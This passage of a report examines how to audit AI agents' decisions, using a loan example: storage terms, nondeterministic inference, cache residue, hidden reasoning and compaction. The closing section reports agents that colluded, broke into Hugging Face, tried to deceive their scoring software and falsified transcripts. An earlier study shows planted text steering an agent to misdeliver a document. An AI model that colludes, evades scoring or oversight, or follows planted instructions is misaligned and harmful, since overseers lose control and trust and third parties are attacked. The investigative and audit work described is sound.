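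These percentages show why a failed rerun is weak evidence. If the employer has redesigned its website and the agent can't find the staff page in month 18, it may still have found the page easily on day 0. The percentages don't show how often a current agent would fail, because larger models would probably cope better with a redesign.

### Errors and missing answers

An agent may also base a decision on a response that wasn't a proper answer. *MegaWika 2* (2025), which presents a collection of Wikipedia articles with the text of the web sources they cite, describes how fetching these sources can fail. Some websites send a "not found" page with the status code that normally means success. Others return a paywall or a page of navigation links. A program that checks only the status code would pass all of these to a model as if they were the requested source.

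The employer's website, for example, could have been down for a few minutes on day 0, and the agent could have taken a "not found" message as a sign that the employer had closed. If the page were online in month 18, the officer would read it and see no reason for concern. The page has since gone, so she gets an error too, but she can't tell from it whether the agent got one. A timeout at the credit bureau would be just as hard to detect later. If the agent's program had filled in a default score when the bureau failed to respond, asking the bureau again would return a real score and hide the fault.

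An auditor sometimes needs to know that an agent did not search. In *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which repeated the same questions on several AI search services, ChatGPT cited at least one source in only 42.2% of runs. The paper attributes this to ChatGPT's tendency to skip web search for questions about definitions. For questions about recent events, skipping the search can produce a wrong answer. When Kirsten and colleagues asked for the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death, an older OpenAI model that could choose whether to search lacked recent information and reported that he was alive. A decision record should therefore include failed calls and show when the agent made no call.

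### Is the lender allowed to keep a copy?

The lender could avoid these problems by copying each response as it arrived, for example with a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the service. The lender is free to copy its own documents, but it may not be able to see an outside service's material or have permission to keep it.

Search-grounding services are an example. Microsoft stated in its 2025 documentation for Azure agents that developers and users "don't have access to raw content" from Grounding with Bing Search. They receive the model's answer, links to the websites it used and a link to the Bing query. Google Cloud defines the "Grounded Results" of its search service as responses that Google generates from the prompt and its search results. So even if the lender recorded everything it received, it would have the answer written from the search results but not the passages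 the model read.

Both companies also limit what customers may do with the answers. One of Google's services uses Google Maps, and its terms show that a data vendor can impose shorter limits than a search engine.

| Service | Date of terms | What the customer may store |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding with Google Search | July 2026 | Answers for up to two years, either to improve how it displays them or to show users their chat history; also answers that the law requires it to keep |
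| Grounding with Google Maps | July 2026 | Answers for up to 90 days to improve how it displays them, or up to six months in a user's chat history |
| Grounding with Bing Search, in enterprise products | November 2025 | Answers that form part of its own work, as far as copyright law allows |
| Grounding with Bing Search, in other products | November 2025 | Nothing |

Because a decision record is neither a display test nor a chat history, the lender would have to rely on the exception for legal duties in Google's search terms, which permits storage "for the minimum time necessary to comply with applicable law or regulations." Regulation B's 25-month rule would create such a duty only if it covers material that an agent read but never saved. If it does, the lender may keep Google's answer for the full 25 months. Otherwise, the contract appears to prohibit the lender from keeping the copy that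 would let it defend its decision.

Even a lawful copy might be difficult to use, because Google separately prohibits customers from analysing the answers, and the exception for legal duties mentions only copying and storing. Google probably did not intend to obstruct audits, but a cautious lender would want written confirmation that it may analyse the copies for an audit. The clause on Google Maps has no exception for legal duties.

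For enterprise products, Microsoft allows a customer to archive answers "as an integrated part of its own work product", as long as the archive doesn't become a substitute for the search service. A single loan file might qualify. A searchable store of answers from 100,000 loan files looks more like the "database of Bing Services Output" that Microsoft gives as an example of a prohibited use. Archiving aside, Microsoft permits the use of these answers only in "internet search experiences", which show users relevant results and help them find the original websites. An agent that reads the results in the background and returns a loan decision probably doesn't fit that description. For non-enterprise products, the terms prohibit customers from copying, storing, caching or archiving the output.

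The lender might try to get around these limits by saving the web pages the answer links to. Google prohibits using the links to find pages to scrape, and Microsoft's enterprise terms include a similar restriction.

These rules also change often. Google Cloud lists changes to its search-grounding terms in November 2025, February 2026 and April 2026. In July 2025, Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* allowed customers to store Google Maps text for 30 days; the limit for the same purpose is now 90 days. The lender should therefore keep a copy of the terms that applied on day 0, or it may be unable to show why it kept one response and discarded another.

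If the lender can't lawfully keep the material, it can still record what it requested, when, and that a response arrived. The officer would then know that evidence is missing, but not what it was. Avoiding such services would be safer for decisions that people can contest. The lender could have its agent fetch the employer's page directly, subject to copyright and the website's terms, or buy data under a contract that allows storage for at least as long as an applicant can appeal. Privacy law may limit what the lender keeps in either case.

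### Could an auditor ask the provider instead?

If the provider has its own records, a regulator could ask Google or the credit bureau what it returned on day 0, and might trust that answer more than a file the lender had controlled for 18 months. It might then seem unnecessary for the lender to keep copies.

This is unlikely to work for search grounding, because Google Cloud keeps the queries and related context for up to three days, without linking them to a customer. The terms for Web Grounding for Enterprise, a version of the service, omit this logging clause. The period used to be longer. Google Cloud documentation from September 2025 describes keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days, which would still have been far too short for an appeal in month 18.

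Bing's logs may last longer, but they would be hard to use. Agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product, send their searches to Bing without a customer identifier, so Microsoft says the log "can't single out an organization or users." This protects customers' privacy, but Microsoft could not pick out the lender's searches for a regulator. An officer with the exact query and time might try to find a matching entry, but Microsoft describes the log as a record of queries and does not say that it includes the results.

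Search engines also hold copies of web pages. *Wholesaling of Search Indexes* (2025), by the News Media Alliance, a publishers' trade body critical of how search companies use these copies, describes Google's index as closed to the public. Google's separate cache was publicly accessible. Bing's crawler revisits pages at regular intervals to update its copies. Search companies need the current version of the employer's page to answer today's searches, but have much less reason to keep the version from day 0.

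A credit bureau is more likely to have a record of its answer. The lender is an identifiable customer, and the hard inquiry should show that it requested the file on day 0. The bureau may also have kept the score it sent, in which case the objection succeeds for that item. But the bureau decides whether to keep the score, and the lender would find out only after the dispute began. A provider's record also covers only the provider's own systems. If the connection failed after the bureau sent a score of 612, the bureau would have logged a successful response that the agent never received.

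### What a dated archive can show

Some sources keep a public history. A company register may show who the directors were on a given date, and a financial exchange can supply past prices. Web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine hold dated copies of pages. Search results, personalised price quotes, seat availability and error messages usually have no such history.

A record of past values recovers some of the data behind a service, but not the response the agent received. An exchange's history might show a share price of $50.10 at noon, while an agent using a delayed feed at that time received the 11:45 price. Organisations also correct their records. An agent may have acted on an unemployment figure that the statistics office later revised, and the current table might show only the revised figure. In both cases, an auditor relying on the archived value could mistake a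 correct use of the available data for an error.

To find the score, the officer should first check the lender's own papers, since the message to the applicant may include the 612. Otherwise, she could ask the bureau to recalculate the score from its archived files. Suppose the bureau has monthly copies, which give 605 two weeks before day 0 and 620 two weeks after. A score of 612 would then be plausible, but so would 608 or 618. If the lender's cut-off were 610, she could not tell whether the agent had received a passing score. She also couldn't rule out that the agent had received a default value after a timeout.

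A web archive may have a copy of the employer's page, but coverage is uneven. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* reports that in a 2007 study, Dimitrova and Bugeja could retrieve only about 53% of dead online citations from the Wayback Machine. The archive has developed a great deal since, so the figure is probably higher today, but an archive might rarely or never save a small employer's staff page.

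Archived pages are not always faithful copies, either. An archive may save a page's text and images at different times and combine them when someone opens the page. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) cites a paper titled "Only one out of five archived web pages existed as presented". This is less serious if an agent read only the text, but it could matter if the agent relied on a chart or photograph.

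If the archive has copies with identical text from shortly before and shortly after day 0, the officer can reasonably infer what the page contained when the agent visited. If the copies differ, she can't tell which version was online. Even matching copies don't show whether the agent received the whole page, a shortened version or an error.

Scholars have tried to solve the same problem for citations. Under a proposal called Robust Links, an author would archive a web page when citing it and attach the archived copy's details to the link. The lender's agent could similarly ask a web archive to save the employer's page on day 0. This would give the officer a dated, independent copy, which is valuable if she doesn't trust the lender. But the archive would make its own request, a little later and as a different caller, and might receive a different page, so the lender would still need to save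 what its agent received.

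## Why running the model again does not bring back its earlier text

Suppose the model is still in service and the lender kept everything its agent received on day 0, including the assembled instructions, the policy passages, the score of 612 and the employer's web page. The lender did not keep the 2,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning, so the appeals officer tries to recover them by sending the same material to the same model. She will probably get different reasoning and may get a different decision.

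### Sampling and temperature

The probabilities used in sampling come from scores that the model computes for every possible next token. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

If there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being chosen at T = 1 and an 88% chance at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, its chance approaches 100%.

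Even a small chance of drawing a different token at each position can make an exact repeat of a long text unlikely. If the software had a 99.9% chance of drawing the original token at each of 2,000 positions, it would reproduce the whole text only about 14% of the time. At 99% per token, the chance would be about two in a billion.

The lender could make the random draws repeatable by recording their seed, if the provider lets customers set one. The lender could also set the temperature to zero, which makes the software choose the highest-scoring token every time. Both methods work only if the model computes the same scores again. Khatchadourian warns that a seed does not guarantee exact repetition, whether the model runs on a remote service or a local machine.

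### Why the scores change

Computers store these scores, and the numbers behind them, with a limited number of significant digits. The total of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of addition:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change any of the stored digits of 10²⁰, so it disappears. The example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. The post also gives an example with eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produces 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

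A language model performs a huge number of such sums. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated a large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the result was identical every time. Engineers often blamed the variation on the GPU's many cores, which work in parallel and might finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that this wasn't the main cause.

The order of addition changes mainly because the server processes a varying number of other customers' requests alongside the lender's. It groups requests into batches to save time, and its software divides the sums among the cores according to the size of the batch. Each core can work on complete sums when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then add the partial totals. The lender's request can therefore get slightly different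 scores depending on how busy the server is.

The batch size is therefore also transient state. The lender can't see it on day 0, and the officer can't recreate it in month 18 by sending the same request.

### How one token changes the rest

These rounding differences are usually too small to change which token has the highest score. But when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher. The chosen token then becomes part of the input for every later token.

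Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. There were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, on Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

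These figures also limit how often a rerun would recover a particular answer. The chance that two randomly picked answers match is at least 1 in 80 and at most the share of the most common answer, so it is between about 1% and 8%. The post does not include this calculation, and the chance would differ for another prompt or server.

A rerun is more likely to reproduce a short text than a long one. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then repeated them on a server handling about six requests a second. Each output was 512 tokens long. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some outputs matched completely. After the first difference, most outputs diverged again almost immediately.

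A rerun can change the wording without changing the decision. In Khatchadourian's compliance task, a small local model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave the same recorded decision in all eight runs on each of the 50 cases, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. Under the same settings, GPT-OSS 20B did so on 86% of cases. Gemini Flash's decisions also varied between runs at temperature zero. The Claude runs used the provider's default temperature, so they provide little evidence about whether temperature zero makes decisions stable. The study did not isolate the cause of the changes, but it shows that temperature zero doesn't guarantee a stable decision, let alone the same reasoning.

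### Making the computation repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab proposed fixing this with batch-invariant computation, in which the software adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. It also made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on the standard server, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved version.

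Two widely used programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes based on this idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers built on the lab's work. DeepSeek also uses batch-invariant computation in the system that trains its V4 model. A company that runs its own model can turn on the vLLM or SGLang mode, but a lender using a hosted model depends on the provider to do so. In January 2026, Gond and colleagues wrote that deterministic inference was still used mostly for debugging and verification.

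Besides batch size, runs can differ in how the server splits a long prompt and whether it reuses calculations from an earlier request. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines determinism more broadly. A system is deterministic if, with a fixed model and set-up, the same prompt and the same starting state of the sampler always produce scores that are identical to the last bit. This definition also covers temperatures above zero, because the random draws start from the same state.

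The two programs were tested against this definition on a single GPU. The table gives the number of comparisons in which all the scores matched. The comparisons in the table used one of the available versions of the attention code, the part of the software that relates each token to earlier ones.

| Model and server mode | Different batches | Prompt split differently | Tokens processed together or one by one | Earlier work reused |
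|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM batch-invariant | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SGLang deterministic | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B, vLLM batch-invariant | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B, SGLang deterministic | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

With a different version of the attention code, SGLang matched every comparison for Llama, but neither program matched every comparison for Gemma. A mismatch here means only that some score differed, and the chosen token would often stay the same. Still, a lender can't assume that a mode called "deterministic" will reproduce its particular model's text.

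Qin and colleagues also built their own server, Vosti, and used software to check a mathematical proof that it meets the definition under stated assumptions. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. In a simulated agent workload, it finished sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but it was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and the standard modes of both programs. Vosti currently runs on only one GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. These limits rule out many of the largest models.

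Other researchers have tried to reduce the slowdown. Gond and colleagues found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, SGLang slowed all 11, and total output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415. Their alternative generates text at full speed, then recomputes it in blocks of a fixed size. If a token differs, the server goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. Only requests that need a repeatable answer go through this check, so a lender could use it just for loan decisions. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads each computation to control its size, and reports 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant methods.

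### When the request is not the whole input

Even perfectly repeatable computation would not guarantee the same text if the saved request omitted something the model used. A model computes numbers called keys and values for each token and uses them again when processing later tokens. Servers store these numbers in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

vLLM's cache reuses stored numbers only when a new request begins with exactly the same tokens, so it can affect the rounding but can't introduce text that is missing from the request. Some applications instead keep a session's cache open and send only the newest message. The model then continues from whatever the cache contains, even if the application has since deleted some of that text from its own transcript.

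Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested what happens when the transcript and the cache differ. Their agent first explored a step that included planted text naming the wrong recipient for a sensitive document. The application rejected the step and removed it from the transcript but kept the cache, then asked the model to deliver the document. The test covered seven open-weight models, three sources for the planted text and three strengths of wording, for a total of 63 cases.

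In 25 of the 63 cases, the agent sent the document to the wrong recipient, although the request did not contain the planted text. When the researchers rebuilt the cache from the corrected transcript, the agent never made this error. Replacing only the planted name in the old text with neutral words of the same length also eliminated all 25 failures. The failures were therefore caused by the cache's content rather than its length. Chance was not a factor, because the software always chose the highest-scoring token.

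An auditor with a complete log of requests would struggle to explain those 25 decisions, because rerunning the logged conversation with a clean cache would produce the correct recipient and make the original decision look impossible.

The 25 cases are not a measure of how often this happens in practice, because the researchers designed them to expose the problem. Results also varied greatly between models, with two failing in all nine of their cases and three failing in none. Zhang and Yang also list the caches of commercial providers as unknown. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) cite the result in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* and expect the problem mainly in conversations that keep a session open on the server.

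They recommend recording the server's cache and session identifiers alongside each saved state of the agent. If a commercial provider hides these identifiers, the agent program should record that they were unavailable. After abandoning a step, the program should resend the whole prompt rather than rely on anything the server kept. The identifiers can help an auditor check whether a session continued after a rejected step, but once the server has cleared its cache, they can't show what it contained.

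A simpler version of the same gap occurs when the provider stores the conversation. With some services, the customer's program sends only the new message and a conversation number. If the lender logs only that request, its record refers to earlier messages that the provider may later delete. The lender can avoid this by sending the full conversation each time and keeping a copy.

### Testing whether the saved state is complete

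A lender may not know what its record omits. In *Transfiver*, Park, Yoon and Lim (2026) propose a test that could reveal missing state even if no one has identified it first. They study an assistant whose memory users can inspect and correct, and they want this visible memory to contain everything from past conversations that can affect future answers.

To check this, someone saves the model and its memory, loads both into a fresh process and gives the copy the same next input as the original. If the random draws also match, the two should produce the same scores and the same updated memory. If they don't, something outside the saved memory is affecting the model. Formally, if H and H′ are two histories that leave the same saved state S, then for every possible next input c,

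S(H) = S(H′) ⇒ Law(F(H, c)) = Law(F(H′, c)),

where F is the system's behaviour and Law means the probabilities of its possible outcomes.

The published evidence for the design is limited. In all 44 test conversations, the system displayed the same memory entries after saving and reloading. But the saved file did not yet include the entries' sources, importance or usage counts, so the result covers only the part of the memory that this version of the system reads.

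The lender could run the same test on day 0, while the original session is still open. It would load the decision record into a fresh process, with no earlier session or cache, and give that process and the original session the same next message. The computation would have to be deterministic, or ordinary rounding differences could be mistaken for missing state.

It is also important to compare the scores, not just the decisions. In 38 of Zhang and Yang's 63 cases, the agent chose the correct recipient even though the cache still contained the rejected text. Comparing decisions would have missed the hidden text in all 38, while comparing scores would probably have revealed it. Passing the test with a few inputs still wouldn't prove that the record is complete, because the requirement applies to every possible input.

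### Retired models and unchanged names

By month 18, the provider has retired the lender's model, so the officer can't rerun it. Advance notice of a retirement gives customers time to move to another model, but it doesn't help an applicant who appeals after the old one is gone. The lender couldn't use the notice period to recover old reasoning either, because the service's answers vary from run to run.

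A model can also change while its name stays the same. Some names always refer to the provider's latest version, so the lender should record the exact version if the service reports it. Even an exact version name may identify only the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The provider could still move the model to different chips, update the serving software or store the weights with fewer digits. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a calculation that repeats perfectly on one machine may give a different result with another GPU or software version.

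The lender would find such changes hard to detect. Since answers vary with server load, one new answer to an old test question proves little. The lender could repeat many questions many times and look for a shift in the answers, but this would show only that something had changed, and would not recover the reasoning from day 0.

### Could open weights remove the need to keep the text?

A lender could avoid these problems by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines with deterministic software. It might then argue that it need not store the model's text, because it can regenerate it whenever someone appeals.

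This argument is sound under strict conditions. The lender needs the same input, token for token, and the same weights, number format, sampling settings and seed. It also needs the same serving software and compiler, running on suitable hardware. The guarantee Qin and colleagues prove does not cover a different compiler version or type of hardware, so the lender may have to keep, or be able to rent, an old GPU for as long as applicants can appeal.

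Even then, the lender could recompute only what the model generated. Let x₁ be the text the model receives first, y_k the text it generates at step k, and r_k the response from the search or tool it calls. If F is the deterministic model and the plus signs join pieces of text, then

y_k = F(x_k) and x_{k+1} = x_k + y_k + r_k.

Anyone who has F, x₁ and all the responses can calculate every y_k in turn. Without the responses, the calculation stops at the first tool call. In the loan case, the model would generate the same request to the credit bureau as on day 0, but the lender could not continue without the recorded score of 612. The lender would also need to have recorded the retrieved passages, the employer's web page and any errors or timeouts.

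Discarding the text also saves little. Two thousand tokens take up roughly 10 kilobytes, so the reasoning for 100,000 loans would fit in about a gigabyte. Preserving a working copy of the whole system for 18 months would probably cost far more than storing the text. And if an overlooked software update changed one token and everything after it, the officer would have no original text to check the new output against.

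## Reasoning and working notes that are hidden, shortened or discarded

Storing the 2,000 tokens of reasoning behind the declined loan would cost almost nothing, but a lender can store only what it receives. The provider of a hosted model may return no reasoning, a summary of it, or an encrypted copy that the lender can't read. The lender's own agent program can lose text too. It condenses earlier steps when a run gets too long, and it may overwrite old notes before the model reaches its decision.

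### What the provider returns

According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning to customers, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, lists no setting that returns the raw text, so customers can choose only a summary or an empty field. Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older models return the summary by default, but Opus 5.5 and most other recent models return the empty field. A lender that relied on the default would stop receiving summaries when it upgraded to one of these newer models, and might not notice because the agent would keep working.

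A summary is also limited as evidence. A different model writes it, and the model that makes the decision never receives it, so the summary had no influence on the decision. The appeals officer can't check it against the text that did. If the summary doesn't mention the employer's web page, the reasoning may not have mentioned it either, or the summarising model may have left it out. The lender can at least estimate how much shorter the summary is, because Anthropic charges for every token of the original reasoning. If the lender paid for 2,000 tokens and received a summary of 150, the summary is less than a tenth as long as the original.

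OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models and reports only its length. Customers can request a summary, but one doesn't always arrive. A reply in the 2026 forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* confirms that three GPT-5 models returned empty summaries to customers who chose the "concise" setting. An older thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, describes a similar problem with the o3 model, particularly in requests that include tools, as an agent's normally do. The lender's program should therefore check on day 0 that it has received a summary.

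Both companies can also return the full reasoning in encrypted form, so that a model can continue its reasoning over several requests without the customer seeing the text. When the model calls a tool, the agent program receives an encrypted block and sends it back unchanged with the tool response. The provider's server decrypts the block and puts the original reasoning back into the model's input. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, the service also uses the block to verify that Claude generated the reasoning.

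Some users discover that the reasoning is encrypted only when they look for it. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the saved sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and finding a 600-character encrypted signature but no reasoning.

The lender could keep such a block until month 18, but it would need the provider's help to read it. Sending the block back to the service would not reveal the text. OpenAI's models can use a block only if a model from the same family produced it, and even then the service does not display the text. Anthropic may refuse a request that tries to make a model repeat its internal reasoning in its answer. A regulator might persuade or order the provider to decrypt the block, if the provider still had the key. The lender should therefore keep the block, since it takes up little space and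 the lender can't get another copy later. McCanna reports that an enterprise agreement can give a customer access to the full reasoning, so a large lender might also try to negotiate access in advance.

A company that runs an open-weight model can read everything the model generates. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that its open-weight model, gpt-oss, writes its reasoning in a separate channel. It says that after the model gives a final answer, the agent program should remove that reasoning from the input for the next turn. The company can still save the reasoning elsewhere, but if its program logs only the current input, the reasoning will be lost at the next turn.

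| Model and setting | What the customer can read | What the customer can store but not read |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, default setting | No reasoning | Encrypted copy |
| Claude Opus 5.5, summaries switched on | Summary by another model | Encrypted copy |
| OpenAI's hosted models, responses not stored at OpenAI | Summary, on request | Encrypted copy |
| OpenAI's hosted models, responses stored at OpenAI | Summary, on request | Identifier of the stored response |
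| gpt-oss on the customer's own machines | Full reasoning | Nothing |

### How long OpenAI keeps its copy

If the lender has only an identifier, the evidence lasts only as long as OpenAI keeps its copy. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company keeps stored responses for at least 30 days by default. It also keeps abuse-detection logs, usually for up to 30 days. It gives prompts and responses as examples of what these logs contain, so it is unclear whether they include the raw reasoning. The KV cache lasts no more than 24 hours.

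An applicant who appeals in month 18 would be about 17 months too late for most of this material. The main exception is a conversation the customer saves at OpenAI, which stays until someone deletes it. OpenAI may also keep its abuse logs longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm, but the lender can't rely on either.

OpenAI promises eligible customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it will not retain their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. A lender has good reason to want this because it leaves fewer copies of applicants' financial details, but it also makes the lender the only party with a record of the decision.

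### How an instruction disappears during a long run

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Web pages and tool responses can fill this window quickly, so many agent programs use compaction, which replaces older text with a shorter version.

Suppose an employee of the lender starts the loan review by telling the agent to ignore the applicant's student-loan payment, because her employer has taken it over. The applicant earns $3,000 a month and has $1,260 in monthly debt payments, including $120 for the student loan. Her debts are 42% of her income with the student loan and 38% without it, and the limit is 40%. The run then continues as follows:

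1. The program adds the policy passages, the credit-bureau response and a very long web page to the model's input.
2. Before the next call, it counts the tokens and finds that the input is close to the limit.
3. It asks a model to summarise the older messages. The summary gives the applicant's income, her total debts and the 40% limit, but leaves out the employee's instruction.
4. The program replaces the older messages with the summary and keeps the newest ones word for word.
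5. The model divides $1,260 by $3,000, gets 42% and declines the loan.

The model applied the policy correctly to the figures it had. If the appeals officer saw only the final request, she would find nothing wrong. If she had the original conversation but not the summary, she would probably conclude that the model had ignored an instruction. She needs the text from before and after compaction to see that the program removed the instruction.

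Losses like this may be common. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on a suite called ConPACT, in which compaction kept an average of 17% of users' constraints. Most survived when a separate step first identified them and then attached them to the shortened text. In other tests, replacing old tool responses with placeholders worked as well as summarising them on programming tasks, and cost less. Shah and Kathrotia infer that constraints disappear mainly because a model rewrites the text, rather than because the text gets shorter.

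Long runs may be compacted several times, with each new summary based partly on the last. If each pass independently had a 90% chance of keeping a given instruction, the instruction would have a 59% chance of remaining after five passes.

Compaction can also remove reasoning that the program meant to keep. In a notice to developers, Anthropic says that for some accounts its service will reject an encrypted reasoning block if anything before it has changed, including the instructions, the tools or earlier messages. An agent program that rewrites old messages would probably trigger this rejection. The customer can drop the block and continue, but the model will no longer see that reasoning. The decision record should therefore show which blocks the program sent back and which it dropped.

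Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording which constraints and identifiers each compaction kept or dropped, along with a pointer to the full conversation. They also suggest having a model check each summary against the list of constraints and having ordinary software block the summary if a constraint is missing. The checking model can also make mistakes, so its prompt and answer should be recorded. OpenAI also offers compaction on its own servers, and retains no data from it if the customer has turned off storage. In that case, the lender has to keep whatever OpenAI returns.

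### Notes that replace earlier notes

Some agents also keep a scratchpad of working notes, summaries or memories that they write for their own later steps. Part of it may last from one run to the next. The program typically picks out facts from a conversation, saves them as short entries and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. When several entries cover the same subject, it may merge them or overwrite an older one.

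Merging can change how reliable a statement appears to be. A note might begin as "A caller who did not give his name said the applicant is about to lose her job" and end up as "The applicant is about to lose her job." Shah and Kathrotia call this authority collapse, because the claim survives without the limits on its use. It occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model in the research they cite. Labelling each entry with its source's level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

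If the lender saved only the final scratchpad, the officer would see an unqualified statement about the applicant's job and have no reason to suspect the caller. The error can also start in compaction. If a program extracts its memories from a summary instead of the original conversation, it stores any mistake in the summary as fact.

Agents need to know which facts are out of date. In another test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, agents whose memory only ever grew did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Accuracy held up when the system revoked the contradicted entries. The program can stop the agent from retrieving an old entry but keep a copy for auditors, with a note of what replaced it and when. Shah and Kathrotia add that the conversation behind a memory should be kept as long as the memory itself, because otherwise no one can trace the claim to its source.

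Researchers have given this problem less attention than helping agents remember. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works related to agents that carry information from one task to the next. It found more work on accumulating and retrieving this information than on governing it, recovering from errors or deleting it. It calls rollback, or returning an agent to an earlier state, "the rarest capability". The collection covers research papers and was not meant to be exhaustive, so it is only indirect evidence of what companies do. But a lender that buys a memory system shouldn't assume the system keeps old entries or tracks where each one came from.

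### An investigation in which the reasoning survived

An incident at OpenAI shows what investigators can learn when they have the agents' reasoning. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but many had found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI let three researchers examine the records at its offices over six days. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research.

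The two main sources of evidence in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) were a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and raw reasoning of one agent. The investigators could reconstruct what had happened from these records, but they could not question or rerun the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

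The reasoning was most valuable for establishing motive. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, an article in The Decoder written before the investigation, relays OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to their test. But within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required. If they had only wanted the answers, they would have had little reason to go on and attack another company.

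According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve legitimately, so they wanted to find out how the scoring worked and deceive it. OpenAI had not implemented this check, so an investigator who knew only how the test worked would not have guessed that the agents were trying to defeat one.

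The investigators had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scoring software or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore opportunistically | 44 |
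| Carry out work assigned by another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

When the model had to pick a main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring software for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. OpenAI's early account was therefore partly right but incomplete. Wijk and colleagues warn that the two motives were hard to separate and that they did not have time to check the labels in detail.

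The investigators could also tell from the records that the agents were working together, rather than independently acting on the same idea. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators could match almost any message to the agent that wrote it, then look at the reasoning of the agents that read it. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One agent that agreed to a request to do this wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Many also wrote that the attack was outside their task, which makes it hard to argue that they had misunderstood their instructions.

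These findings depended on having enough transcripts. OpenAI first provided about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. It later added 1,196, some of them duplicates, from agents that had used the message board. The investigators then realized that a name appearing throughout the messages was the name of an agent, and usually referred to one of the main coordinators. They had previously thought it referred to a phase of the agents' project.

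Several things remained uncertain even with the larger set:

- **Missing activity.** Most transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent had done, partly because the systems on which the agents ran had reset during the test. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.
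- **Altered records.** At least 96 transcripts contained tool responses that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones.
- **AI readers.** Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. This model made errors, and about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were running on it.
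- **Limited scope.** The investigators looked almost entirely at one week in July. How the behaviour arose during training was outside their remit.

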